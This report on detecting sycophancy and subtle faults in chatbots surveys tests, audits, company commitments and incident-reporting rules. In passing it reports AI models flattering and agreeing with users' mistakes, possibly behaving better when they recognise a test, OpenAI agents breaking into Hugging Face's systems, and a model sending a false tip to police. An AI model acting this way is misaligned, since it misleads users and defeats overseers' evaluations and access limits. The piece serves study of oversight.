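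Some evidence counts against a steady trend towards more sycophancy. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that in Rathje and colleagues' experiment on gun control, GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly make people's views more extreme. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, although many users then missed GPT-4o's warmth. So a company can act against its users' preferences, at least after a public embarrassment. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. That seems right, but weak pressure to reduce sycophancy doesn't imply that it will steadily increase.

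### Can better-informed buyers protect everyone else?

Hospitals, banks and other large customers can test models before they buy. They have the resources to run the roughly 1,550 conversations per model needed to tell a 1% fault rate from a 3% one. If enough of these customers refuse to buy sycophantic models, individual users could benefit too.

But organisations don't always want what their users want. A shop might test several models and buy the one that steers customers most effectively. Test results can also go out of date. Companies such as DeepSeek release new versions under the same name, and a buyer would have to repeat the test after each one.

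Experienced users also help others by sharing what they find. One programmer who posts a reproducible bug can save thousands of people from discovering it themselves. Sharing works less well for personal advice, because other people can't easily reproduce an answer that depends on one user's history and chatbot memories. A model's bad reputation can also outlast the fault that caused it, as the complaints about Opus 4.7 may have done.

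Companies react quickly to faults that users can see. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, which suggests that even sycophancy draws a backlash when it is blatant. A milder version might have stayed in use for months. If companies let complaints decide which faults they fix first, they may spend too little on the ones that nobody notices.

The OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o were right, so experienced testers can choose well by feel, but a single case can't show how reliably. Their unease is probably most useful as a reason to run a specific test, such as a forced choice about which version agrees with users more.

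### Which check suits which fault?

In the table below, statistical tests include behavioural evaluations. The last column is a judgement, because researchers have mostly studied these checks separately.

| Fault | How often it appears | Can users see it? | Can users check it? | Likeliest to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray foreign characters or broken code | In a few answers | Yes | Yes, at once | Users |
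| Gushing praise for everyone | In most answers | Yes, but some like it | Partly, by asking again with the opposite slant | Expert testers |
| False statements in fluent prose | In some answers | Seldom | Only with a source or knowledge of the subject | Statistical tests with known answers |
| Agreement with a mistaken plan | Only when the user is mistaken | Seldom | Seldom | Statistical tests with planted mistakes |
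| Unannounced change of model | In every answer | Sometimes | No | Statistical tests |
| Hidden promotion | When a sponsored product is relevant | Only by comparing descriptions | Seldom | Outside audits |
| Special treatment of one group | Only for that group | No | No | Outside audits with extra access |

Whether a fault gets reported seems to depend more on whether users can check for it than on how often it occurs. With millions of users, someone will soon run into broken code even if it is rare. A model may agree with users' mistaken plans far more often without anyone reporting it.

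Which check to use also depends on who wants to find the fault. A company that told its chatbot to promote certain products has no reason to publish a test that would reveal this. An outside auditor could ask the chatbot for the same kind of product many times and compare how it describes sponsored and unsponsored options.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

Before the GPT-4o incident, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to block releases. In May 2025, it said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases,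 an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early and give feedback.

In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to let more users test models before release. This may catch faults that users dislike. But if OpenAI only asks volunteers which version they prefer, it could repeat the mistake it made with GPT‑4o.

OpenAI kept at least part of its promise. It tested GPT-5 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages and in early A/B tests on real traffic. In the A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The system card does not give a score that would have blocked the release. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it used the same scoring method in the tests, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that method detects, and the tests would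 miss the rest.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports adding an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI lists the evaluation among protections against harmful cyber actions and misalignment, so it is unclear whether sycophancy alone could block a model.

In April 2026, after the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less intelligent would also get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. Opus 4.6 had missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 could spot it when given all the relevant code, and then improved its automated code review.

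There is little public evidence on whether Anthropic kept these promises. Complaints about later models don't settle the question, since people also complain about harmless updates. The extra precautions apply to changes that might reduce intelligence, so a change that made Claude more agreeable without affecting the code it writes might not trigger them.

All these rules slow down releases, including those that fix other faults. Gradual rollouts limit the harm from a bad update, but they also reduce the number of complaints that could reveal it. If a service has ten million conversations a day, an update spoils one in 5,000, and users report one in 100 of the spoiled conversations, a full release produces 2,000 bad conversations and 20 reports a day. A release to 1% of users produces only 20 bad conversations a day, but the company gets one report every five days. The company therefore can't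 count on complaints during a gradual rollout and has to look for faults itself.

### Audits before release

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require behavioural audits for sycophancy before a model's release. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general made a similar request in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked them to commit to changes by 16 January 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The requested changes included safety tests, recall procedures and independent audits aimed at "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Fox Rothschild, 2025). The letter could not by itself force the companies to comply.

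The European Union has a more detailed scheme. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, particularly where people can't reasonably detect the influence. This definition would probably cover a chatbot that secretly steered millions of voters, but probably not one that agrees too readily with café owners, because nobody is using it strategically.

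The code also requires independent outside evaluations unless the company has looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To use the second exception, the company must not know of any change in the model's tendencies that would materially increase the risk. A model with a subtle fault could therefore qualify if the company hasn't noticed the fault.

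Time is a serious obstacle. The code considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so evaluating each one in turn would have taken 100 working days. Full audits for new models and shorter automated tests for updates would be more practical, but the sycophantic GPT-4o was an update, so it would have received only the shorter tests.

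Auditors also need a standard for when a model should not agree with a user. If a government set that standard for moral or political questions, companies might train models to repeat official opinions. Auditors could avoid much of this risk by testing whether a model agrees with factual mistakes, and whether it switches sides when the user changes the slant of a question. But a model that recognises the test may still behave better than it does with real users.

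American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California's law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish evidence that government bodies can verify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach but argues that California needs stronger independent evaluation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But disclosure helps with subtle faults only if the company has measured them.

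### Telling users that a model has changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Later in the same post, it said only that it would "try" to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect users.

Its record since then is mixed. OpenAI admitted the accidental cut in thinking time in January 2026 in its release notes. But Abraham and Bucknall found that no chatbot provider in their sample discloses which dated version is running.

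Users can learn from a notice when to compare answers, but not whether the new model is worse. Notices could also cause false alarms. Mohanty and colleagues' participants often reported changes that hadn't happened, and an announcement would probably make people more likely to do so. Users may ignore frequent notices, and details about safety filters could help people get around the filters.

Dated version numbers would help outside testers more than pop-up messages would. It would help even more if companies kept the old version available for a few weeks, so that testers could compare it directly with the new one. Keeping the old version running would take computing power, and it would be a bad idea if the update fixed a dangerous fault.

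The attorneys general asked for another kind of notice, a permanent warning about harmful outputs on the screen where people type. Such a warning looks the same beside good and bad answers, so it doesn't help users tell which ones to distrust. It may lower their threshold for suspicion (their criterion) without much improving their ability to tell good advice from bad (their d′).

### Reporting incidents

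In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain that US companies have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it hasn't caused concrete harm. Existing laws cover some cases, such as data breaches and false claims about a product's safety. New rules for AI incidents mostly concern disasters and loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes its 72-hour reporting deadline and high threshold for harm. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach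 its operator's controls.

| Scheme | Binding? | What companies report | Does it cover subtle misbehaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Critical incidents, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | Hardly ever |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Deaths within 10 days, serious harm to physical or mental health within 15 | Only once someone links it to serious harm |
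| US federal guidance | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | No, if the model only gives bad advice or follows orders to steer |

Even major incidents can fall outside mandatory reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI wants companies to report near misses and incidents during testing too, and independent investigators to examine the serious ones.

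Deadlines also do little about faults nobody has noticed. The EU code's deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, even though a message to the police is much easier to recognise as a fault than a slightly too generous opinion of a business plan.

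*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that reporting systems can take information from users and victims as well as companies. The EU code calls for companies to tell users about reporting channels and to look for incidents on social media. These measures may reveal serious harm that a company has missed, but users can't report flattery they mistook for good advice.

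Companies have reason to resist detailed reports because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what engineers knew could help someone sue or prosecute the company. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early. If that protection is too broad, victims may find it harder to get compensation. New York instead exempts the reports from its public records law, which may encourage candour but keeps outside researchers from learning from them.

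Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and continues to add safeguards. Courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Suits like these depend on severe harm that someone has traced to a chatbot, so a failed café would rarely lead to one.

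Reporting by large developers also leaves out much of the AI that people use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. Someone can run an open model on their own computer, and if something goes wrong, its developer may never learn about it.

Reporting rates of sycophancy would make more sense than reporting individual incidents, because even a rare fault can produce thousands of cases, too many to investigate one by one. A company could report, for example, that unwarranted agreement had risen from 1% to 3% after an update. A regulator would have to specify the prompts and check the judge's error rates. Otherwise, a company could lower its reported rate by using a judge that misses more cases.
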